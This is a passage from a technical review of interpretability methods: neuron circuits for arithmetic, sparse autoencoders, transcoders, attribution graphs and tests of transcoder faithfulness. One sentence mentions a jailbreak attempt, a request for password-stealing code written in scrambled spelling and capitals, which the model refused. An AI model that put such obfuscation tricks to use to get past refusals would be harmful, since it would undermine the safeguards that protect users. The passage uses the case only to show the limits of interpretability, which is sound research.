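The trained weights match this description well. Most neurons in the main model use one circle almost exclusively, the writing angle is very nearly twice the reading angle, and the angles are spread fairly evenly. Summing over the actual neurons for every possible input gives a result within 3% to 5% of the integral. Earlier researchers had shown that the MLP doubles angles, but only by running it on every input.

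In 100 of 151 models trained from different random starts, every neuron read from and wrote to matching circles. In 78 of those 100, the writing angle was close to twice the reading angle on every circle.

The integral also leaves out part of the main model's behaviour. When a and b lie on opposite sides of a circle, their average is close to the centre, so the signal on that circle nearly disappears. A formula that includes this drop explains 86% of the variance in the logits, while one without it explains 98%. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a weaker second component in each neuron, usually at twice the main frequency. This component adds most to the correct answer when the main signal is weakest.

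This account explains the nonlinearity and covers nearly the whole layer. The researchers could read the circles from the weights, but it helped that they knew the task and that only 59 numbers could appear as inputs.

### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

Researchers who understand a model should be able to prove that it works without running it on every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to measure understanding. It compares the accuracy that a proof guarantees with the proof's length, estimated by the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it. A better explanation should allow a shorter proof with the same guarantee.

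Their models had a single attention head and no MLP, and they had to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. That makes about 17 million possible inputs. The results, averaged over 151 models, were:

| proof | guaranteed accuracy | operations |
|---|---|---|
| **run every input** | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ |
| **use the QK and OV circuits** | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| **also use what the circuits do** | 70.2% | 2²¹ |

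The second proof is about four million times shorter, because separating the circuits leaves only inputs with at most three different numbers to check. The third also uses the fact that the head attends more to larger numbers. Its guarantee is lower because a proof must assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. Small leftover errors in several matrices may mostly cancel in the real model, but unless someone can show why, the proof has to add them up.

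Yip and colleagues applied the same standard to their MLP. ReLU(z) equals z/2 + |z|/2, and only the second term is nonlinear. For that term, they proved that the layer's sum differs from the integral by at most 48% to 70%, depending on the circle. Computing the bound takes one pass over the neurons' angles and weights. Any bound below 100% shows that the explanation has some content, but these bounds are at least ten times the actual error. They don't know how to prove efficiently that gaps between neurons in one part of the circle cancel crowding in another.

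Such proofs are much harder to build for language models. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to build them from learned features instead of writing one by hand for each task. In a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, this gave informative bounds for a single MLP layer but not for the whole model. One source of error is that many features feed into the same neuron. On average, the strongest feature supplied only 30% of the total size of a neuron's inputs.

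### Twenty-eight neurons that add

Models trained on ordinary text also learn to add. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes arithmetic in Llama 3 8B as a collection of separate rules. In the first MLP layer, for example, one neuron responds to numbers above 100 and another to numbers that end in 8. About 1% of that layer's neurons were enough for the arithmetic circuit to work well.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found more organisation in the related Llama 3.1 8B. They asked it to add numbers from 1 to 100 and to answer questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model uses the same neurons for both tasks. For the August question, it first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then turns 14 into February.

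Finding these neurons took data as well as weights. To learn a small set of directions in the residual stream that carry the answer, the team copied part of the vector from one prompt to another and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. This showed that the model combines the two inputs in the MLP of layer 18. For each of that layer's 14,336 neurons, they then calculated what fraction of its writing vector's length lies within the learned directions. For example, if the only such direction were the first coordinate, a neuron that writes (3, 4) would score 3/5 = 0.6. For addition, 28 neurons scored above 0.4.

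Switching off these 28 neurons reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that transcoders trained on this layer learn close copies of the 28 neurons, which suggests that the set is not an artefact of how the team chose it.

The neurons form groups, each responding to the sum in a cycle of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. As in the modular addition model, each group writes to its own circle, and its neurons' outputs add up to a vector that points to the answer. For "four hours after 18:00", the sum is 22, so the cycle-of-10 group points to 2 and the cycle-of-2 group points to "even". The short cycles make the answer more precise. When Feucht and colleagues switched off the two neurons that distinguish odd from even, probability moved from the correct answer to its neighbours.

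In questions about hours, weekdays and months, about 17 of the 28 neurons read one input with the gate vector and the other with the up vector. In one, the gate vector responds to times that are multiples of five, such as 15:00, and the up vector responds to offsets one above a multiple of five, such as six hours. Multiplying the two readings lets the neuron detect the combination, so the gated nonlinearity has a clear purpose here. But in plain addition, both vectors of every neuron respond to both numbers. The team describes the resulting activity but gives no formula for it like the integral for modular addition.

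They also think they missed some neurons with long cycles, because when only the 28 are active, most of the new errors occur when both numbers are large. They did not analyse how later layers turn the sum into a month or weekday, which is often where the model fails. For example, it gets "twenty months after October" wrong, for which the correct sum is 30. But in 63% of tests on month questions that the model answered incorrectly, copying its internal answer into an addition prompt produced the correct sum, as it did for this question.

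## What do sparse autoencoders and transcoders each recover?

If single neurons mix several features, researchers can try to learn the features instead. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a list of features from the activations at one point in a model. A transcoder learns features that replace a whole MLP layer. People can often name the features that either method learns, but only a transcoder provides fixed connections from one layer's features to the next layer's that bypass the original neurons.

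### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network with one hidden layer. It turns an activation vector x into a longer list of feature values f, and then rebuilds x from that list:

f = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = b_dec + f₁ d₁ + f₂ d₂ + …

The first line is the encoder, in which each row of W_enc tests for one feature. The second is the decoder, which gives each feature a direction dᵢ of length 1 and adds fᵢ units of it. Training minimises

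|x − x̂|² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that keeps most feature values at 0. The constant λ sets the balance between them. Without the penalty, an SAE trained on ReLU neurons could copy each neuron into its own feature. It would then rebuild x perfectly, but researchers would learn nothing new from its features.

In the earlier example of three features in two neurons, A sets the neurons to (1, 0), B to (1, 1) and C to (0, 1). An SAE can rebuild (1, 1) from A and C, each with a value of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. It can also use a single feature with the direction (0.71, 0.71) and a value of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Both rebuild the vector equally well, but the single feature has the lower penalty, so training favours a separate feature for B. The SAE will then show B on a text that contains A and C rather than B, because A and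 C together also set the neurons to (1, 1).

The penalty also makes feature values too small. If one feature has to rebuild a value of 1 and λ is 0.2, the loss (1 − f)² + 0.2f is lowest at f = 0.9. Many newer SAEs drop the penalty and instead keep only the k largest feature values on each token, a rule called TopK.

### 4,096 features from 512 neurons

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on the MLP layer of a language model with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 ReLU neurons. The SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 features and were trained on 8 billion samples of the neurons' values. The researchers studied one with 4,096 features most closely. Of that SAE's features, 168 never activated on 100 million examples, and another 292 activated on fewer than one in a million examples.

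One of the remaining features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate the feature. That share rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when its value is above 5. No single neuron responds specifically to Arabic script. The feature's direction has weights of at least 0.1 on 27 neurons, and the neuron that tracks it most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Switching the feature off made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, which is good evidence that the model uses the feature, because the SAE was trained only on the neurons' values and not on their effects on the output.

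To check more typical features, a team member rated features and neurons without knowing which were which, using examples from the whole range of activation. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, on a scale where anything above 8 was fairly clear. The gap is much larger than in the blind rating by Ye and colleagues, whose rater looked only at the strongest activations, where neurons are clearest. Features may also be easier to separate in a one-layer model.

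Bricken and colleagues then replaced the neurons' values with the SAE's reconstruction. This preserved 79% of the MLP layer's contribution to the model's predictions, and an SAE with 131,072 features preserved 94.5%. They warn that recovering the rest may take more and more features, each contributing less.

### Factorising the activations directly

An SAE has to learn an encoder that works on any activation vector. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, do without one. They place the neuron values for many tokens side by side as the columns of a matrix A and look for two matrices whose product approximates it:

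A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z is a feature, a weighted group of neurons. The entries of Y are nonnegative and give each feature's strength on each token. The method keeps only the largest weights in each column of Z, so each feature involves few neurons.

For example, suppose three neurons have the values (3, 2, 0) on "Monday" and (3, 0, 2) on "Tuesday". If each word has its own feature, both groups contain the first neuron, the "Monday" group adds the second, and the "Tuesday" group adds the third. Shafran and colleagues found this pattern in real models, where the weekdays share a core set of neurons and other neurons distinguish the days. Multiplying a group by W_out gives the vector its feature writes to the residual stream, so this half of the description comes from the model's weights.

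The team tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 small, with 100 to 400 features per layer. More than 75% of the features matched sentences about their concept better than neutral sentences. The features did about as well on this test as public SAEs trained on MLP outputs, and better than SAEs of the same size trained on the same data, though the team thinks better tuning would help small SAEs. The features also steered the model's text towards a concept better than SAEs did. But a few hundred features can only coarsely summarize a layer with thousands of neurons.

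### What an SAE leaves inside the MLP

Both methods identify the features present at one point in the model, but neither shows how an MLP layer turns its input features into its output features. A researcher can train one SAE on the layer's input and another on its output, but getting from the first set of features to the second still requires rebuilding the input vector, running the original MLP with all its neurons, and encoding the result.

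*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) uses surnames to illustrate the problem. Suppose that, on one text, removing a feature for Polish surnames from the MLP's input switches off some feature in its output. This shows that the connection matters on that text, but not whether English surnames would have the same effect or whether Polish surnames always do.

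Measuring slopes doesn't solve this. As with the AND neuron, a slope is accurate only near the input where it was measured, and a slope averaged over many texts may not be accurate for any of them.

*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tries to simplify the map between the two lists so that each input feature affects only a few output features. It trains one SAE on the MLP's input and another on its output at the same time, each with k active features per token. Besides the reconstruction errors, the training loss includes a term that pushes the slopes between input and output features towards 0. Only active features count, so each token has at most k² slopes, or 1,024 if k is 32. But the slopes are still taken through the original nonlinearity, and they can change from one text to the next.

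### Replacing the layer with a transcoder

A transcoder avoids the original MLP by learning a substitute for it. It has the same form as a standard MLP layer, with many more hidden units:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

The hidden units are the features. Feature i reads with an encoder vector eᵢ, a row of W_enc, and writes a decoder vector dᵢ, a column of W_dec. The loss is

|MLP(x) − TC(x)|² + λ (z₁ + z₂ + …)

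Apart from small differences in the biases, a transcoder differs from an SAE only in its target. An SAE reconstructs its own input, while a transcoder takes the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output.

The fixed connections follow in three steps. First, take a feature j in a later layer. If it is active, its value is eⱼ · x plus a bias, where x is the residual stream at that layer. Second, x is the sum of everything that earlier layers have written, so one earlier MLP layer contributes eⱼ · MLP(x_earlier), where x_earlier is that layer's input. Third, replace that MLP with its transcoder, whose output is a sum of decoder vectors. Ignoring its bias, the contribution becomes

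z₁ (d₁ · eⱼ) + z₂ (d₂ · eⱼ) + …

Each term is a feature's activation on this text multiplied by a number that depends only on the trained weights. That number is the virtual weight from the start of the report, computed between two learned features instead of two neurons.

Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates. An early feature for Polish surnames writes (2, 1), and a later feature for surnames in general reads with (1, 1) and has a bias of −2. The fixed connection between them is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3. If the Polish feature has the value 2 on some token, it adds 6 to the later feature, which ends up at 4 after the bias. If its value is 0.5, it adds only 1.5, and the later feature stays off. An early feature for English surnames that writes (1, 1) has a fixed connection of 2, so English surnames activate the later feature too, and the researcher learns this without finding a text that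 contains one.

The same idea works through an attention head. If token t attends to token s with weight A_ts, feature i at token s contributes

A_ts zᵢ (eⱼᵀ W_OV dᵢ)

to feature j at token t. The last factor is again fixed. With W_OV = [[1, 0], [0, −1]], the head turns the Polish feature's (2, 1) into (2, −1), so the connection through the head is 1 instead of 3. If the attention weight is 0.5 and the feature's value is 2, it adds 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 1. The formula takes the attention weight as given and doesn't explain it. It also leaves out layer normalisation, which Dunefsky and colleagues treat as a scaling factor that they estimate from activations.

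A transcoder gives researchers linear paths between features, as the OV circuit does between words. But they are then reading a substitute that was trained on a particular set of texts and only approximates the layer.

### Tests on small models

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on GPT-2 small and the open models Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. Each transcoder had 32 times as many features as the residual stream has coordinates, or 24,576 for GPT-2 small. The team replaced one MLP layer with its transcoder and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. With the same number of active features, transcoders did at least as well as SAEs trained on the layer's output, though the team had tuned the learning rate only for transcoders. The SAEs had a different advantage, because an SAE receives the MLP's true output and only has to reconstruct it.

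In a blind rating of 50 features of each kind from Pythia-410M, 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features had a clear meaning. That difference could easily be due to chance. Among the features with a clear meaning, 6 transcoder features and 16 SAE features responded to a single token regardless of context.

Using the connections to work out what a feature does is a better test of them. The team picked random features from a transcoder in GPT-2 small and tried to work out what each one did without reading any text that activated it. They could look at which earlier features contributed to it, and at which words in the vocabulary would activate those earlier features most, which W_Eᵀ eᵢ gives directly from the weights. For one feature, the contributions came from features for semicolons, years such as 1973, opening brackets and surnames. The team guessed that it responds to semicolons in citations.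 They were right, as the texts that activated it most included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". But they had used activations from the hidden texts to find which connections mattered, so the weights alone did not give the answer.

They also examined how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. Earlier work traced this to neurons in one of the last MLP layers. In the transcoder for that layer, important features respond to a range of years and raise the logits of the years that follow. Their strongest fixed connections through one attention head included connections with features for two-digit numbers, although such numbers make up only 100 of the model's about 50,000 tokens. A handful of features recovered most of the model's performance, and matching them took many more neurons. But adding the 24th feature reduced performance sharply, apparently because it raised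 the logits of all years equally. Even the full transcoder did not match the original layer.

### Skip transcoders

With 32 active features, a transcoder's output can respond to small changes in its input in at most 32 independent directions, while an ordinary MLP layer's output can respond in hundreds. Suppose part of a layer's job is to add half of its input back to the residual stream. One matrix describes this part completely, but a transcoder would need hundreds of active features to reproduce it exactly.

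Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, therefore add a matrix that bypasses the features:

f(x) = W_dec TopK(W_enc x + b_enc) + W_skip x + b_dec

They compared these skip transcoders with SAEs trained on MLP outputs, with 32 features active per token. For the description score, a language model read a description of each feature and judged which texts activate it, so guessing would score about 50%. The other measure is how much the model's prediction loss rose when the substitute replaced the layer's output:

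| model | description score, SAE | description score, skip transcoder | loss increase, SAE | loss increase, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia-160M** | 70.2% | 80.9% | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| **Pythia-410M** | 72.7% | 83.8% | 0.49% | 0.43% |
| **Llama 3.2 1B** | 71.7% | 79.4% | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| **Gemma 2 2B** | 75.8% | 79.6% | 1.60% | 0.53% |

For Pythia-160M they also trained a transcoder without the skip matrix. Its description score was 78.7%, close to the skip transcoder's, but it raised the loss by 1.23%, slightly more than the SAE did. So most of the gain in readability comes from predicting the output from the input, and the skip matrix mainly improves accuracy. The description scores deserve some caution, since Ye and colleagues found that even a layer with random weights did fairly well on this kind of test.

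Paths through the skip matrix are linear, so an earlier feature i affects a later feature j with the fixed strength eⱼᵀ W_skip dᵢ, as if through an attention head that always attends fully to the current token. But W_skip is dense, and Paulo and colleagues did not try to interpret it, so the part of the layer's computation that it carries has yet to be interpreted.

### Features that write to many layers

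Models often strengthen the same feature in one layer after another. Separate transcoders then learn a copy of it for each layer, and a researcher has to follow a long chain of near-duplicates. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from the stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's MLP and all later ones. The approximation to the MLP output at layer 3, for example, is

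W_dec(1→3) z₁ + W_dec(2→3) z₂ + W_dec(3→3) z₃

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are now the lists of feature values at layers 1, 2 and 3. The encoder uses JumpReLU, which leaves values above a threshold unchanged and sets the rest to 0. Training minimises the reconstruction errors of all layers together, plus a penalty that levels off as a feature's value grows and so behaves more like a count of active features.

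The fixed connection between two features now uses the sum of several decoder vectors. If a feature from layer 1 writes (1, 0) at layer 1 and (2, 1) at layer 2, those vectors sum to (3, 1). If a feature at layer 3 reads with (1, 1), the connection is (3, 1) · (1, 1) = 4.

For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders gave a path through seven features that all stood for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them with features in the first layer, and the average path from the prompt to the output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. Shorter paths are easier to read, but the original model may still go through the longer chain.

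The extra decoders add many parameters and take a lot of compute to train. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, trained a cross-layer transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers. The number of decoder vectors per feature falls from 16 in the first layer to one in the last. Since the stream has 2,048 coordinates, the transcoder has about 20 billion parameters, to imitate part of a model with about one billion. Training took 17 hours on eight high-end GPUs. Their cross-layer transcoders typically explain 70% to 80% of the variance in the MLP outputs.

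Ameisen and colleagues trained their transcoders on an 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest for the small model had 10 million features, with about 88 active on each token, and a reconstruction error of 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active on each token, and an error of 21.7%. When they replaced all the MLP layers of the small model at once, its most likely next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts. They had chosen prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident, so the rate on ordinary text should be higher.

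### Attribution graphs

A replacement model that picks a different token from the original half of the time is a poor basis for explaining the original's answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement model for each prompt they study. They fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original model's run on that prompt. At every layer and token, they also add the difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's. The corrected model gives the same output as the original on that prompt, and its only remaining nonlinearities are the feature thresholds.

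The result is an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the possible outputs and the corrections, which appear as error nodes. The weight of an edge from a feature to another node is the feature's activation times the total strength of the linear paths between them, including those through attention heads.

The surname example gives a small graph of this kind. Suppose the Polish-surname feature is active on the current token and on an earlier one that a head attends to. On the current token, the transcoder's output is (4, 2), but the true MLP output is (4.3, 1.9), so the error is (0.3, −0.1). The later surname feature then receives:

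| source | calculation | contribution |
|---|---|---|
| **Polish feature, same token** | 2 × 3 | 6 |
| **Polish feature, earlier token, through the head** | 0.5 × 2 × 1 | 1 |
| **error node** | (0.3, −0.1) · (1, 1) | 0.2 |
| **bias** | | −2 |

The contributions add up to the feature's value of 5.2. With a ReLU layer of neurons in between, the value would not be a sum of separate contributions from other features, because each one's effect would depend on the others.

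Real graphs are much larger, and even a short prompt can produce one with millions of edges. Removing the least influential 90% of nodes loses about 20% of the explained influence, but often still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Researchers then group similar features by hand.

For the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one route that tracks the last digits and others that track the rough size of the sum. Along the first route, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that combination, which activates features for sums that end in 5. Suppressing "ends in 6" changed the answer from 95 to 98, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9. But suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, so the graph predicts which part of the answer will change better than it predicts the new digit.

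No single feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two separate numbers. A feature's input is a sum of contributions from each number, so its input on 1 + 4 plus its input on 2 + 3 equals its input on 1 + 3 plus its input on 2 + 4. If the feature is active on the first two problems, it must also be active on at least one of the other two, neither of which sums to 5. Detecting the sum therefore requires an intermediate step, which the combination features provide.

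*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) used ordinary per-layer transcoders to build such graphs for Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. One prompt ends with "Someone who handles financial records is", and the largest model continues with "an". In the graph, features for "accountant" are already active and feed features that promote "an". Setting such features to 0 made the models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying them by five helped on prompts the models had got wrong. The effects were much weaker when all other features were held fixed, which is expected if the "accountant" features work mainly through the "an" features. Neither change made much difference when the right word was "a".

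### What the graphs don't explain

The linear paths depend on holding attention fixed, so a graph can show which information a head moved but not why. In a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph for Haiku traced the answer "B" to a feature that is active after the label of the correct option. It didn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Kamath and colleagues later added the missing explanation by splitting attention scores into contributions from pairs of features, which is possible because the scores are bilinear.

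Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back from the output stops when it reaches one. Ameisen and colleagues measure the share of influence on the output that they can trace back to the prompt through features. On one prompt, this share was 61% for a cross-layer transcoder and 37% for separate transcoders with the same total number of features. It can be far lower on unusual text. When a user asked Haiku for password-stealing code in scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the team couldn't trace the features behind the model's refusal. A transcoder learns from ordinary text, so it tends to fail on the strange inputs that people worried about hidden behaviour most want to understand.

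Each graph of this kind describes a single prompt. The fixed connections could in principle describe all prompts, but many of the large connections join features that are never active together, so researchers often reweight them by how often the features are active together. The corrected model matches the original by construction on the prompt it was corrected for, so the match doesn't show whether the two would respond alike if someone changed a feature.

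### Features that split

Researchers choose how many features an SAE or transcoder has, and this number affects which features appear. When Bricken and colleagues increased their SAE from 512 features to 4,096, the number of features for base64 (a way of writing data as text) rose from one to three, and at 16,384 there were many more. They call this feature splitting. A larger SAE had over a hundred features that mainly responded to the word "the" in different contexts.

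Feature splitting also affects transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, and features became less general as the transcoder grew.

A general feature can fail to activate on an input that has a more specific feature, which researchers call absorption. For example, a feature for words that start with L may stay off on "lion" because "lion" has its own feature. The arithmetic is the same as for feature B. If "starts with L" has the direction (1, 0) and the rest of "lion" has the direction (0, 1), using both features adds a sparsity penalty of 2λ, while using a single feature for the whole word adds only 1.41λ. Paulo and colleagues found about as much absorption in transcoders as in SAEs, which makes sense because both are trained to be sparse in the same way.

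This makes it harder to read a layer feature by feature. A researcher who finds the "starts with L" feature and reads its fixed connections will miss what the layer does with "lion". Shafran and colleagues factorised their features a second time, which merged groups for JavaScript and Python into one for programming. Ameisen and colleagues merge features by hand for each prompt, which is slow and makes it hard to compare prompts. Training a smaller transcoder would reduce splitting but leave more of the computation in the error nodes.

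## Does a transcoder compute what the MLP computes?

A transcoder learns only to predict an MLP layer's output, and there can be several ways to compute the same output. If the transcoder's way differs from the MLP's, its features and connections misdescribe the model, even though they describe the transcoder correctly. The best evidence so far, from the later layers of open models, suggests that a transcoder computes the output the way the MLP does mainly where its features copy single neurons.

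### Output, predictions and mechanism

Researchers can judge a substitute by its output, by its effect on the model's predictions, or by its mechanism. The usual measure for the output is the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = average of |MLP(x) − TC(x)|² / average of |MLP(x) − m|²

where m is the layer's average output. A perfect copy has an FVU of 0, and a substitute that always predicts the average has an FVU of 1.

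For predictions, researchers use KL divergence. If the original model gives the possible next tokens the probabilities p₁, p₂, … and the model with the substitute gives them q₁, q₂, …, then

KL = p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/q₂) + …

For example, changing two probabilities from 80% and 20% to 60% and 40% gives a KL divergence of 0.09. A low FVU doesn't guarantee a low KL divergence, or the reverse, because some parts of an MLP's output have no effect on later layers and others have a large effect. This is how thresholded neurons with a trained correction could beat transcoders on KL divergence while reconstructing the output less accurately.

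Neither measure tests whether the transcoder uses the same mechanism as the MLP. Ameisen and colleagues call a substitute mechanistically faithful to the extent that it responds to changes in the same way as the original. For very small changes to the input, the Jacobian describes the whole response. Researchers therefore flatten the two Jacobians into vectors and compute their cosine similarity. A value of 1 means the responses are the same except for a constant factor, and 0 means they are unrelated.

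Suppose an MLP layer has two neurons and outputs ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂), and that real texts only ever produce the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A transcoder could use three features:

a = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂), which writes (1, 0)

b = ReLU(x₂ − 2x₁), which writes (0, 1)

c = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which writes (1, 1)

| input | MLP layer | transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
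| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 0.6 | 1, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6 |
| 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |

On real texts (the first three rows), the transcoder's output matches the MLP's exactly, and it needs only one active feature for (1, 1), where the MLP uses two neurons. But the MLP handles its two inputs separately, while in the transcoder, lowering x₂ from 1 to 0.6 also lowers the output for x₁. At (1, 1), the MLP's Jacobian has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), while both rows of the transcoder's are (1, 1), so the cosine similarity between the two Jacobians is 0.71.

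Training can produce features like c. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained transcoders to imitate a layer that outputs the absolute value of each of its inputs. When trained on random inputs, the transcoders learned the layer's own neurons almost exactly. Olah then made one input, with a 1 in each of its first three coordinates and 0 elsewhere, appear 5% of the time. The transcoders learned a feature for that input alone, although the layer doesn't treat it specially. Such features became more likely with more repetition and a stronger sparsity penalty. Web text is full of repeated passages, so the same conditions hold for transcoders trained on language models.

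Adding the difference between the two Jacobians to the training loss largely removed the extra feature. Olah presents this result as preliminary and mentions two difficulties. A transcoder might learn to match the Jacobian with features that have large weights but are barely active. And if a layer's features share neurons, part of its Jacobian is only a by-product of the sharing, so a perfect match may not be desirable. Olah also sees reason for optimism, because a single-layer transcoder has to reproduce the residual stream after one step of computation, which limits how far its method can depart from the model's.

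### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how closely 13 openly available transcoders resemble the layers they replace. The transcoders belong to Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. For each feature, they looked for a neuron that reads and writes in nearly the same directions. They compared the feature's encoder vector with both of a gated neuron's effective reading directions, and the feature's decoder vector with the neuron's W_down,ᵢ. They call the feature a neuron feature if its reading and writing cosines with the same neuron both exceed a cutoff, usually 0.6 or 0.7.

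A match this close is very unlikely to be an accident. In Gemma 3 4B, whose residual stream has 2,560 coordinates, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. In most of the transcoders, the neuron features also form a separate cluster, so the cutoff isn't an arbitrary point in a continuous range.

Neuron features are a minority of the features in a transcoder but are active far more often than the rest. With a cutoff of 0.6, the shares two thirds of the way through four Gemma 3 models were:

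| model | share of all features | share of feature activations |
|---|---|---|
| **1B** | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| **4B** | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| **12B** | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| **27B** | 37.1% | 82.8% |

These transcoders all have about 262,000 features, while the larger models have more neurons to copy, which may explain the rise. With the stricter cutoff of 0.7, neuron features made up between 14% and 59% of activations, averaged over the second half of each model, and more than half in seven of the 13 transcoders. They were usually less common in early layers. In attribution graphs, which were built for nine of the transcoders, they made up at least roughly 40% of the feature nodes in the last third of the layers for every transcoder.

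A neuron's value also predicts almost perfectly whether its neuron feature is active, though the feature is typically active only about a third as often as the neuron. So the feature behaves like a copy of the neuron with a higher threshold.

### Agreement between Jacobians

The Jacobian of a ReLU or JumpReLU transcoder is a sum with one term for each active feature:

d₁ e₁ᵀ + d₂ e₂ᵀ + …

where eᵢ and dᵢ are the feature's encoder and decoder vectors. Researchers can therefore leave out some features and see how much of the agreement with the MLP remains. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski measured a cosine of about 0.3 for the full transcoder. The neuron features alone reached the same value, while the other features reached only about 0.05. Keeping the same number of the MLP's own strongest neurons did better than the transcoder. In the late layers of six Gemma transcoders,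 the advantage was between 0.1 and 0.2.

No transcoder with only about 47 active features could match the full Jacobian, so a cosine of 0.3 is not as bad as it looks. But the strongest neurons, subject to the same limit, come fairly close to the best possible cosine, so the limit doesn't explain why transcoders do worse than neurons.

The MLP's Jacobian is a sum over neurons, but comparing features with it doesn't necessarily favour neuron features, because a feature that combines several neurons can score just as well. Suppose ten neurons are active, their reading vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and the same is true of their writing vectors. A copy of one neuron then has a cosine of 1/√10, or 0.32, with the layer's Jacobian. So does a feature that reads the average of the ten reading directions and writes the average of the ten writing directions. If the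 other features in Gemma's transcoders combined active neurons in this way, they should have scored much higher than they did.

Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that their result covers only very small changes to the input. A feature could have the wrong slope at one point and still correctly predict the effect of removing a whole concept. The study also used mostly English text and only dense base models, which use all their neurons on every token and haven't been trained to follow instructions.

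### Training the same transcoder twice

If a transcoder finds real parts of a layer, training it again from different random weights should find the same parts. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B and counted a feature as stable if the other transcoder had one with similar reading and writing directions. For transcoders that keep the 64 largest features on each token, the counts were:

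| features in the transcoder | stable features | neuron features | both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **32,000** | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| **256,000** | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| **1 million** | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

Making the transcoder about 30 times larger only doubled the number of stable features. The largest transcoder had about as many stable features as the layer has neurons, counting each neuron's positive and negative values separately (20,480). Neuron features made up 78% of the stable features in the smallest transcoder and about half in the largest.

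The pattern was different for JumpReLU transcoders, the type used for most of the 13 open transcoders. One had 262,000 features, of which about 67,000 were stable but only 13,000 were neuron features. So at least 54,000 features reappeared in a second training run without resembling any neuron, and Shabalin and Piotrowski don't know what they are. Stability alone doesn't make these features faithful, since training could produce a feature for a repeated passage every time, as in Olah's example, even if the layer has no such feature. But it does show that they aren't just left over from the random starting weights.

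In the transcoders that keep only the largest features, many features seem to be partly left over from their random initialization. The encoder vectors of neuron features ended up unrelated to their starting values, while those of the other features had a median cosine of 0.48 with theirs. Some had a cosine above 0.8, so training had hardly turned them. In the JumpReLU transcoder, most features that were ever active had moved far from their starting values.

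The researchers then initialized the encoder with slightly noisy neuron directions instead of random ones. Training reached the same loss faster and left fewer features that never activated. The share of features whose encoder had a cosine above 0.5 with some neuron rose from 11% to 92%. By the stricter test, which also requires the decoder to match, most features in a similar run were still not neuron features. Even so, two transcoders with very different encoders fit the layer equally well, so a good fit is weak evidence that either found the layer's own directions.

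Even a copy with the same architecture doesn't learn all the same neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained ordinary gated MLPs to imitate one layer of Gemma 3 4B. A copy with the same number of neurons explained 97.7% of the variance but matched only 73% of the original neurons. A copy with an eighth as many neurons explained 85% of the variance but matched under 1% of the original neurons.

### Tests on arithmetic and line breaks

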